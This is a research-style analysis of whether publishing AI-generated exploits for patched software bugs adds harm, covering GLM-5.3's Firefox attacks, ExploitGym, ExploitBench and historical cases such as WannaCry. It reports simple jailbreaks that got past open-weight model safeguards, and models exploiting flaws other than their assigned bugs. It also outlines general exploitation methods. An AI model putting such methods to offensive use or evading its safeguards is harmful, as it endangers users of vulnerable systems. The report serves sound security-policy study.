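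In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3 on the complete Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The model had to build a web page that would send the attacker a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened the page. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

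GLM-5.3 also had to find the bugs, whereas Xiao and colleagues had supplied the relevant code change. Mozilla publishes its security fixes among ordinary improvements and does not label them. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model received one instruction to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release. Without further help, it then picked out the security fixes and decided which bugs to combine.

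The $1,000 leaves out a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment. A real attacker could skip some of that but would probably not get everything right the first time. A similar effort against Google's Chrome also cost around $100,000 and produced no successful attack.

The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished bug, so the public patches alone were not enough for them. Ament and colleagues reported the bug to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later versions may be harder to attack. This test started from public fixes but led to a zero-day in a browser with about 200 million users, which weakens the argument that n-day tests are low-hazard because they reveal no secret flaws.

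The table compares the costs. The CyberBinGym figure is the average cost per task divided by the success rate, so it includes the cost of failed attempts.

| Test | Model | Target | Successful exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Windows kernel | 8, from 21 patches | about $2,000 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Open-source programs | 20, from 100 tasks | about $140 |
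| Wijayadi and colleagues | Opus 5 | Open-source programs | 6, from 100 tasks | about $250 |
| Ament and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Firefox browser | 6, from 6 versions | about $1,000 |

The targets differ too much for the table to rank the models. The CyberBinGym figures are low partly because its programs have fewer mitigations than a browser or an operating system. None of the amounts includes pay for the people who built the harness, but a small criminal group could afford any of them.

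### Why cheap exploits cut both ways

If an attacker can build an exploit for $2,000, a published copy saves them about $2,000 and a day or two. A researcher could reasonably argue that publishing it therefore adds almost no harm.

This works only for attackers who have a capable model without effective safeguards and know how to set it up. Commercial models with their filters on are of little use. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's default filters stopped every attempt. Someone who has only that kind of access and cannot write exploits by hand still gains nearly the whole exploit when one is published, and gets it at the same time as the experts.

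Low costs also make n-days more dangerous in general, because attackers can afford to target old bugs they used to ignore. Most of the added harm comes from the models being available rather than from testers publishing exploits, so each published exploit can add less even as the total harm from unpatched systems rises.

### How the saving shrinks

A published exploit keeps its value for longer when open-weight models are further behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines several cybersecurity benchmarks into one score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that scale, scored as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the average lag in overall ability, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts at four months since January 2026.

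Government testers reached similar figures for slightly older models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable in cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

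Mythos Preview dates from April. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, one should have caught up with it in October or November, which is roughly when the Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3 happened. Anthropic thinks an open-weight model caught up slightly sooner. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

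The lag matters only if the open-weight model will help with an attack. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that contrast, but others reported similar results for GLM models. GLM-5.3 never refused Ament and colleagues, though they had described the task as a security exercise. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.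 On safety, it didn’t*.

An invented example shows how the lag reduces added harm. Suppose only the best closed model can build a certain exploit on the day of the patch. A published copy would then save an attacker without that model 90% of the work. Seven months later, an open-weight model can build the exploit too, so the copy saves only 20% of the work, mostly set-up and computing. If the share of unpatched machines has meanwhile dropped from 100% to 9%, the level at which patching stalled in the Qualys data, and the chance of use has stayed the same, the product of these three factors is about one-fiftieth of what it was. On old firewalls that nobody patches, only the work saved would fall, so waiting seven months would reduce added harm far less.

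The figure of six to seven months is an average over many tasks, so it can't settle any single case. A model can be further behind on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 completed none of the 100 CyberBinGym exploits without a description of the bug, though it triggered most of the bugs. Extra computing can make up some of the difference, as the 48 hours allowed to GLM-5.3 may have done.

The best closed models also keep improving, so open-weight models have to catch up again after each new release. If a test in December 2026 produces an exploit that only the strongest closed model can build, attackers with open-weight models may not match it until mid-2027. If an open-weight model can already exploit the bug, the tested exploit saves attackers little from the first day. A tester can check this by giving the bug to the strongest open-weight model available, though one failed run proves little when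 results vary as much as Codex's did.

### Are attackers already doing this?

Attackers are interested in using AI models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Some had persuaded the model to explain how to get around its own restrictions.

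AI has also reportedly carried out most of the work in some real intrusions. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2025, as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. It adds that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. These cases show that attackers will rely on AI for much of an operation, but they do not establish that a model built any of the exploits from a patch, since an intruder can also get in with a stolen password or an exploit that someone else wrote.

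A June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies is harder to interpret. The agencies, from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI was making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that they no longer think anyone can keep such AI abilities out of the wrong hands. That is a judgement about where things are heading, and it includes no count of attacks.

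In October 2026, a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, including one in the software-development platform GitLab, became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but his best guess is that much of the activity comes from more people working to find and patch flaws. A surge in disclosures gives attackers more patches to build exploits from, but it does not show that they are using AI to build them.

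Investigators may also struggle to tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit, so confirmed cases would probably lag behind actual use. Timing is a more promising clue, because widespread use of AI should lead to more attacks soon after disclosure. VulnCheck saw no such increase through the end of June 2026, which is decent evidence that AI had not transformed n-day attacks by then. However, its data end before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, so they don't show whether this has since changed.

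There is good evidence that many attackers could build a given n-day exploit, but their actual use of AI for n-days is so uncertain that a tester cannot assume they would have built it anyway. Attackers who can build an exploit may also be unable to carry out an attack. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed only 3 of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Attackers who depend on such a model for the whole operation will often fail at some other stage, even with a working exploit. Groups that already know how to find targets and move through a network have more to gain from a published exploit, unless they can build one just as quickly.

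## Does publishing an exploit for a fixed bug lead to more attacks?

Publishing an exploit for a fixed bug can lead to more attacks, and in at least one case it did so on a very large scale. The usual effect is harder to measure. Attackers target bugs with public exploit code far more than other bugs, but they would have targeted many of these bugs anyway, because exploit writers and attackers both prefer serious flaws in popular software.

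### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already had an exploit for it, called EternalBlue. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other stolen NSA tools. WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. It was a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and it used EternalBlue to spread. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

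WannaCry spread using EternalBlue, so linking the published code to the attack does not require statistics. The patch had been public for a month before the leak, and anyone could have built an exploit in that time by comparing the old and new versions of Windows, but no such worm appeared until the NSA's version was available. All three terms of added harm were high, because many machines still lacked the fix, the attack needed no action from the user, and few attackers could have written anything as reliable. NotPetya, another destructive attack, used the same exploit on 27 June, 105 days after the patch.

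The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry. If they are right, a state-backed group relied on published exploit code, which counts against the common argument that only amateurs need it.

WannaCry was unusual, though, because EternalBlue was professional attack software and very few bugs let a worm spread without any help from users. A Firefox exploit that needs someone to open a web page, or a Linux exploit that needs an account on the machine, could not have spread this way. But WannaCry does show that two months of patching don't make every exploit safe to publish.

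### React2Shell

In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of Rapid7 writes that attackers used publicly available code for a working React2Shell attack and targeted more than 50 organisations within hours. React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) is a flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use to build their pages. It lets an attacker run commands on a vulnerable server without logging in.

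Attackers began trying to exploit the React flaw before a working exploit was public. React's developers disclosed the flaw and released the fix on the same day, 3 December 2025. Within hours, Amazon's security team saw groups linked to China trying to exploit it. Much of the exploit code posted by then did not work, though some attackers tried it anyway. A working exploit became public roughly a day after the fix, and over the following days criminals joined in, many of them to install software that mines cryptocurrency.

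Attacks began before there was a good public exploit, and skilled attackers could already tell where to look from the patch and the announcement. The working exploit probably saved less skilled attackers no more than a few days. EternalBlue saved attackers much more time, but this exploit came out when a large share of the servers were still unpatched. A short head start can do a lot of harm in the first week after a fix but very little a year later.

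### How many bugs get a public exploit

Most bugs never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) checked 75,807 vulnerabilities against two well-known public collections of exploits and found that 4.1% had public exploit code within a year. Where code existed, the median time to publication was two days and the mean was 91 days, so most exploits appeared almost at once and a few appeared very late.

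Public exploits usually come after the fix. *State of Exploit Development*, by the security firm Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, covers 11,079 entries with CVE numbers in the Exploit Database, a large public archive. Only 14% appeared before the patch, and on average an exploit came out 37 days after it. An AI researcher who publishes an exploit for a fixed bug is therefore doing what exploit writers usually do.

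The amount of public exploit code has since grown. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 CVEs from 2025, roughly a fifth to a quarter of that year's CVEs. VulnCheck draws on many more sources than Householder and colleagues did, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

### The fifteen-fold difference

The most cited evidence on the effects of public exploits is Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021). Kenna, which sold software that helps companies decide what to patch, commissioned the analysis from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. The data covered nearly 500 organisations with 13 million machines and other assets, and almost 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna and the security company Fortinet supplied records of attacks.

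Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the CVEs, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers had exploited one in five of the bugs with public code and about one in 39 of those without it, an eight-fold difference. But about two-thirds of the exploited bugs had no public code. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* points out that many attacks, such as typing database commands into a web form, need no special code.

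The better-known figure covers only bugs that attackers exploited. Of these, bugs with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Among the exploited bugs that let an attacker run commands remotely, those with public code saw nearly 30 times as much activity.

These comparisons group all public exploit code together, whether it came out before or after the patch, and include simple demonstrations as well as finished attack tools. The figure of 15 is therefore not an estimate of the effect of publishing a working exploit for a fixed bug.

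Kenna's other main finding is that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code appeared before the patch than when it appeared after. This compares publishing before a fix with publishing after one, so it doesn't show whether publishing after a fix is worse than not publishing at all.

The study does show how defenders fared when the patch came first. The patching rates and signature times below come from SC Media's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*. A detection signature is a pattern that lets security software recognise an attack. Cyentia Institute's *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs. Are They MVPs Instead?* describes the earlier round of the research that the last row comes from. In that row, defenders count as ahead when the share of vulnerable machines they had fixed was larger than the share of eventual targets that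 attackers had reached.

| | Exploit code after the patch | Exploit code before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Systems patched after 3 months | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Systems patched after 12 months | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| Median time to a detection signature | 4 days | 27 days |
| Time for which defenders were ahead | about 8 of 15 months | about 3 of 15 months |

Publishing an exploit after the patch is clearly better than publishing it before. Even then, about half of the systems were still vulnerable after three months, and almost 30% after a year. Kenna Security therefore recommended a longer delay between the patch and the exploit, and praised Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown bugs, for waiting an extra 30 days before it publishes full details. The recommendation is sensible, but it is based on how slowly organisations patch. The analysts did not compare exploits published a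 week after the patch with those published three months after it.

### Would the attacks have happened anyway?

People are selective about which bugs they write exploits for. For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 exploit developers. One of them uses Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to pick a published CVE, and writes an exploit for it if nobody else has. An attacker looking for victims would search in much the same way.

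Bugs with published exploits could be attacked far more often than other bugs even if the exploits caused no attacks, because a larger share of them may be in popular products. Suppose there are 1,000 fixed bugs. One hundred are in popular products and draw 1,000 attacks each, while the other 900 are in obscure products and draw 10 each. Researchers publish exploits for 50 bugs in each group, and no attacker ever uses them. The bugs with exploits would still average 505 attacks each, nearly eight times the average of 65 for the rest.

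*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* followed 473 exploited bugs from 2019. There was a burst of exploit code around the day a bug was patched, which the Kenna analysts thought probably reflected a shared realisation that the bug was important. Exploit code came before the first detected attack for 70% of the bugs, and the analysts thought that a causal link "may not be a leap too far". This order is some evidence that exploit code leads to attacks, but exploit writers may simply be quicker than attackers to act on the same news.

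There are two more reasons to think that 15 is too high. Sensors recognise attacks by matching signatures, which are easier to write when the exploit is public, so they are more likely to miss attacks on bugs without public exploits. Also, some recorded attacks are security teams testing their own networks, often with public exploits.

A few bugs may also account for most of the difference. For three-quarters of the 473 bugs in the earlier volume, fewer than one in 11,000 organisations saw an attack using the bug. Only about 6% of the bugs were seen in attacks at one in 100 organisations or more. With numbers this uneven, an average is a poor guide to the typical bug.

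The most direct way to separate cause from correlation is to look for the published code in attack traffic. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, did this with Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made exploits that both security testers and attackers use. They ran its exploits against a decoy computer in their lab, recorded the traffic, and searched for the same patterns in four years of data from about 50 decoy sites in 30 countries.

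Attacks that matched a Metasploit exploit peaked one day after its release and mostly stopped within another day or two. The researchers concluded that a small, organised group was trying every new exploit almost at once. They had expected amateurs to pick up each exploit gradually as word spread. Their first filter kept only traffic that peaked within five days of the release, which weakens the result but does not explain why the peak fell on the first day or why it was so short. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite a more recent case in which attacks began 22 minutes after disclosure, which leaves little time for an attacker to write an exploit from scratch by hand.

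A patch can also lead to attacks without any published exploit. In an early experiment, 14 decoy computers recorded attacks for several weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. When a patch revealed a bug that had not been public before, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a bug became public if there was a patch and 40 days if there was none, which suggests that attackers were learning from the patches. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 bugs in the sample, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. But if an exploit comes out a few days after a patch, some of the rise in attacks between the periods before and after the exploit's release is due to the patch.

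Several stronger studies deal with the release of information about bugs, as opposed to exploits:

- Bilge and Dumitras, whose work *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises, found 18 bugs that attackers were using before anyone had disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Because this compares each bug with itself, the bug's popularity cannot explain the rise. These were zero-days, however, and disclosure brought much more than exploit code.
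- Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared bugs that the finder announced to everyone at once with bugs that the finder first reported privately. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks stayed about the same. Writing in LSE Business Review, the two explain that attacks also ended sooner, probably because defenders reacted faster.
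- Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the large US companies that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview. They more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian companies without access. The number that attackers exploited did not change.

Mosk's result is the most reassuring, because attackers had many more patches to work from and did not exploit more bugs. It also has an advantage over the others, since the extra disclosures came from a new tool and so cannot be explained by attackers' sudden interest in those products. Attackers may lack the time or staff to exploit every bug they could, as Verizon suggested for older bugs. If so, a published exploit might mainly change which bugs they choose. But the companies in Mosk's study released patches and descriptions, and an exploit removes much more of the work than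 those do.

A proper test would involve publishing exploits for a random half of a large set of similar fixed bugs. No study described here comes close to that. The limited evidence suggests that attackers do use published exploits, often within a day, and that this probably moves some attacks earlier and adds others. The average effect is likely well below fifteen-fold, but in rare cases like WannaCry, nearly all the harm depended on the published code.

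### What defenders gain

Many security researchers publish exploits because they think defenders gain more than attackers do. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a post from Johannes Kepler University in Austria, argues from a defence builder's point of view that exploits provide a reliable test. A finished exploit that does something harmless, such as writing a line to a log, shows that a machine is still vulnerable. A crash is harder to interpret, and many people who harden systems lack the skills to turn one into an exploit. An exploit can fail on a vulnerable machine, however, so a failure doesn't show that the machine is safe. The post adds that designers of mitigations can learn from exploits.

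Defenders can also use an exploit to write detection rules. McKee argues that with AI, security companies can now turn a published exploit into rules within seconds. He adds that sophisticated attackers will write their own exploits whether or not researchers publish any, so secrecy mostly keeps information from defenders. Some of VulnCheck's figures support him. Of the 2025 bugs that ransomware gangs used, about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

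Detection rules have often come late. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a tool that turns public exploits into rules for searching a company's logs. For 33 of the bugs its developers examined, Python exploit code had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published the first such rule. During that time, defenders who relied on public rules had no rule for detecting attacks that used the code. Such tools may shorten the delay, which would strengthen the case for publishing exploits. However, the Kenna data show a median of four days to a detection signature when the patch came first, and Unit 42 found that the average exploit appeared 37 days after the patch. Those figures come from different samples, but they suggest that security companies can often write a signature without waiting for a public exploit.

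The third argument is that an exploit shows a bug matters. Owners have far more patches than they can install at once, and a working exploit helps them decide which to install first. Kenna Security advises companies to track new exploits for this reason. That is sound advice for choosing between patches but a poor reason to publish an exploit, because publishing it creates some of the danger that makes the patch urgent. There is also little evidence that publishing exploits leads owners to patch. Owners patched their systems at almost the same rate whether the exploit came before or after the fix. The analysts did not report the rate for bugs with no exploit, which is the comparison needed to test the argument.

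All three benefits require defenders to have the exploit, but they do not obviously require everyone to have it. A security company can write a signature from a private copy. Small organisations do not get private copies, so they would have to wait for that company's product.

### How exploit developers decide

The 16 developers who spoke to Al Alsadi and colleagues included security testers, consultants, company founders and independent researchers from five continents. They used "PoC" for anything from a crash to a finished attack tool. Few considered a patch alone enough reason to publish. One publishes only when a patch is out and users have had "ample time to update", by which he means a few months. Another keeps a finished attack tool private for "a year or two, when everything is fixed". A third said that a patch does not protect everyone immediately. He had helped write a full exploit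 that reached the wrong people and harmed several organisations, and he stepped back from the work afterwards.

Other developers saw less need for caution. One compared an exploit to a knife, which its owner can use to feed a family or to kill somebody. Al Alsadi and colleagues regard this as shifting responsibility to whoever uses the tool. They also found that pride encourages developers to do more dangerous work. One developer said "the most fun" was writing an exploit that is ready for use in an attack.

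The behaviour of software makers most influenced what exploit developers published. One developer reported a flaw to Microsoft, heard nothing useful and put his code online. A patch arrived three days later. Publishing an exploit to press for a patch makes sense only while the bug is unfixed, so this reasoning doesn't support publishing n-day exploits. Private sharing has problems too. Another developer rarely gives his code even to the software's maker, because he has heard of people submitting an exploit in confidence and finding it online a few days later.

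Al Alsadi and colleagues recruited mainly through professional networks, so their sample probably leaves out people who sell exploits to criminals or publish without much thought. The interviews are good evidence of how careful developers reason, but not of how common such care is. The delays these developers described, from a few months to two years, are often longer than Xiao and colleagues' 90-day minimum.

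### Why a tested exploit is different

A growing part of the public exploit code is of little use. VulnCheck found that the number of same-year CVEs with public exploits rose 16.5% from 2024 to 2025. It linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, including code that does not work or misleads the reader. Its chief technology officer, Jacob Baines, called much of the new material "AI-generated slop". VulnCheck did not say what share of the code fails.

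VulnCheck's count of quickly exploited bugs stayed flat while the supply of public exploit code grew. If much of the new code does not run, this is weak evidence that publishing working exploits is harmless, and any argument based on the number of public exploits has the same weakness.

Unlike most public exploit code, an exploit from an AI benchmark has already passed a grader's checks. Publishing it with the matching build and instructions would let an attacker confirm within minutes that it works and then adapt it.

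A published exploit may still fall short of a finished attack tool. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), a statistical model of which bugs attackers will use, counts an exploit as weaponised when it is available in a toolkit such as Metasploit. Attackers had exploited 3.7% of the 25,159 bugs in its data. According to Kenna Security's podcast *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?*, the chance of exploitation rises from 3.7% to 37.1% when a weaponised exploit exists. Toolkit developers favour useful bugs, so this difference also partly reflects which bugs they choose. But it fits the evidence from Metasploit and WannaCry that attackers make most use of code that is ready to run.

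Most benchmark exploits fall between a rough demonstration and a toolkit module. They work but need adapting for a real attack, and a capable model could probably do some of that work with little effort. Benchmarks also produce working exploits in batches, and the published scores show which ones succeeded. An attacker with thousands of exploit files that may not work would have good reason to start with the ones that succeeded in a benchmark.

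## What stays useful to an attacker after the bug is patched?

A patch removes one bug, but the method of exploiting it often works on others. Many of the methods that AI models use in n-day tests have been public for years, so another copy of them helps attackers little. But a test sometimes reveals a method that nobody has described publicly, or a second flaw that may still have no fix. Testers also publish ways to improve the models' performance that are not tied to any one bug.

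### The trigger and the method

After a memory bug is patched, an attacker can often reuse much of the exploit on another bug that causes a similar kind of error. The attacker needs a new trigger, the part that makes the program go wrong in one particular place. The later steps, which turn the error into control of the program, mostly do not depend on the bug. Typically the attacker arranges memory so that the error damages something valuable, works out where the program keeps its code, gets past any other mitigations and then runs commands.

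Google makes this distinction in kernelCTF, its reward scheme for Linux kernel exploits. It tells participants to document which code triggers the bug and which belongs to the later steps. It also pays for new techniques when someone has already exploited the same bug. Such duplicate exploits earned nothing until Google (2022) set a reward of $20,000 or more for those that demonstrated a new technique. Google wanted techniques that would let a researcher plug in a memory bug and immediately gain access to the kernel.

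A method can add far more harm than an exploit for one bug because it can expose far more systems, including those with bugs that nobody has found yet. Suppose an old exploit still works on 20,000 machines and saves an attacker 90% of the work. The method behind it saves 5% of the work on each of ten later bugs, but each bug exposes a million machines. If attackers are equally likely to use either, the method adds about 28 times as much harm. If every attacker already knows the method, it adds no harm because it saves them no work.

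### ExploitGym

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Wang and colleagues took 520 from 161 open-source projects, such as the video library FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 come from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit and the main mitigations switched off.

Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. A task counted as solved only if the exploit used the bug that the team had assigned. The team then reran the solved tasks with standard mitigations on. The last column of the table shows the number of tasks on which a model obtained the secret without using the assigned bug.

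| Model | Solved with the assigned bug | Still solved with mitigations on | Secret obtained another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

When the team allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks at the end, so a two-hour limit was too short to show all it could do. Across all the runs, 239 of the tasks were solved by at least one model.

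Mitigations stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. Chance probably explains some of these failures, because a model can fail on a second attempt at the same task. Still, CyberBinGym showed a similar fall, from 20 exploits to two. Most of the ExploitGym exploits therefore lack what an attacker would need against a well-protected system. The few that get past mitigations would be much more useful to an attacker.

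Those few relied at least partly on methods that were already public. In the kernel, agents got past one mitigation with a method that appears in a Linux exploit from December 2016. In V8, they used methods that researchers had described in 2024, including one already used in a real attack. This is direct evidence that a method can outlast the bug it was first used on, but not that these methods work on today's software, because the benchmark runs old versions. Because the methods were already public, an ExploitGym exploit that repeats them would save a skilled attacker little effort.

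Safety filters don't prevent this kind of reuse. OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 completely, but they apply only to requests to OpenAI's models. Once a tester has published a method, an attacker can give it to a model without filters or follow it by hand.

### When the model uses a different bug

Mythos Preview took an unintended route on 69 tasks and GPT-5.5 did so on 90. Wang and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that the agent had usually found a more powerful flaw near the assigned one. More rarely, it classified the assigned bug as unexploitable and searched elsewhere in the program, sometimes by reading the source code and in a few cases by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs until something breaks.

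These counts are approximate because AI judges sorted the runs. Experts checked 58 runs by hand and found that the Claude judge had twice accepted an exploit for an unrelated bug as a proper solve. That judge alone sorted Mythos Preview's runs, so 69 may be slightly too low. The judges also had to reject copies of known public exploits, so some of the unintended routes may not involve a discovery.

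If one of these flaws was unknown or still unpatched, the model found a zero-day during an n-day test. Wang and colleagues don't report how many such flaws there were, but the number is probably small. The software was old, and Google's automated systems continuously test most of these projects, so developers have probably fixed many of the neighbouring flaws since. The 159 solves also involve fewer than 159 separate flaws if tasks from the same project share a flaw, or if both models found the same one.

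But it would be surprising if none of the unintended solves used a flaw that was still unpatched. In its own search for unknown bugs, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a weakness in FFmpeg that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed since 2010. ExploitGym gives the same model many hours with the same kind of software. If only one in fifty of the unintended solves used an unpatched flaw, there would be about three cases.

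A tester could check whether each flaw still exists by trying to trigger it in the current version of the software. Looking for a crash is better than rerunning the whole exploit, which can fail on a new version for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Until someone does this, the claim that every bug in the benchmark is patched covers only the bugs the testers chose. The team's promise to withhold material on unknown vulnerabilities also depends on someone recognising them as unknown.

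### ExploitBench and an unpublished technique

ExploitBench is smaller and harder, with 41 V8 bugs and all the mitigations that V8 ships with left on. Lee and Brumley gave nine models three runs at each bug and recorded how far each model got on the ladder of 16 capabilities.

All nine models reached the faulty code on at least 38 bugs. Mythos Preview triggered 37 bugs, and on 35 it gained some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, which confines damage to one region. It escaped the sandbox on 21 and ran its own code on 18. GPT-5.5 was the only other model to escape the sandbox in these runs. It triggered 27 bugs, gained some control over memory on 13 and escaped on two. It never ran its own code in these runs, but it did so on one bug when it worked through OpenAI's own agent software. Cheng and colleagues report that the number of bugs on which Mythos Preview ran its own code rose to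 21 with a second set of runs, in which the harness urged models to continue.

The weaker models did best on one type of bug, in which V8 confuses two kinds of data. Bug type mattered much less for Mythos Preview, whose 18 successes covered several types. That fits the idea that the hard part of an exploit is the general method, which a strong model can apply to whatever bug it gets. Lee and Brumley saw models recalling general techniques from their training data, much as a human researcher would, but could not rule out in every case that the models were reciting known exploits.

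In one case the technique may have been new to the public. Published exploits for CVE-2023-6702 worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Reliability matters to attackers because they may get only one attempt. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that the model carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".

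The patch for CVE-2023-6702 does nothing about the technique. If the technique works on other V8 bugs, publishing it would save attackers far more effort than repeating a method from 2016 would. But this is a single example, and Lee does not say how many other bugs the technique would fit. Two experts had already thought of it, so others may have too. Lee and Brumley's decision not to release Mythos Preview's transcripts looks sensible, because the transcripts would contain the details of such a technique.

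### What the Linux walkthroughs teach

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, Mythos Preview chose the 40 Linux bugs it attacked from a list of 100. Carlini and colleagues published two exploits. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day.

The cheaper exploit starts from a flaw that can change a few bits of memory in the wrong place. An automated tool had first reported it as an error in reading memory, which sounds less dangerous. The walkthrough explains how to arrange the kernel's memory so that this small change affects write permissions. The more expensive exploit starts from a flaw that reveals one byte of memory at a time, and it needs a second bug to finish the attack. Its walkthrough explains which kinds of memory a common mitigation leaves readable and what an attacker can learn from them. That explanation would also help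 someone with a different bug that reveals memory in the same way, because they would face the same mitigation.

Carlini and colleagues gave the bugs' age and the unusual permission needed to exploit them as reasons for publishing, but neither limits where the methods can be used. The team was already reporting several similarly complex exploits for unpatched flaws that needed no special permission.

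Their conclusion is still reasonable, for another reason they give. They describe exploit writing as mostly chaining well-understood techniques, and they call one of the main steps in the second walkthrough standard. A skilled attacker would learn little from that walkthrough, but it would give a beginner a clear worked example. Mythos Preview's use of published walkthroughs suggests it would do the same for a model.

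The explanations of how the two exploits work will probably stay useful longer than their code. Anthropic notes that compiling the kernel with different settings would probably break both, but someone who understands why each step works can repair them.

### Which artifacts carry over

The table ranks test artifacts by how much they help with a bug other than the one tested, from least to most.

| Artifact | Use on a different bug | Main limit |
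|---|---|---|
| Crash input | A hint about where similar bugs may be | Triggers only one bug |
| Exploit | Code for the later steps | Often breaks on another version |
| Write-up | Reasons why each step works | Usually covers known techniques |
| Transcript | Failed approaches, other flaws and undescribed methods | Long, and often contains nothing new |
| Harness | Tools and a grader for attacking more bugs, or for training a model | Takes money and skill to run |
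| Elicitation method | Better results from a model on many bugs | May become unnecessary as models improve |

Crash inputs are the least useful to an attacker after the patch because they contain almost none of the exploitation method. In one ExploitGym task, the crash input produced only a harmless error message in the normal version of V8. GPT-5.4 had to identify the underlying bug and find a better trigger before it could take control of the program. Its exploit worked with mitigations off but failed when they were turned back on.

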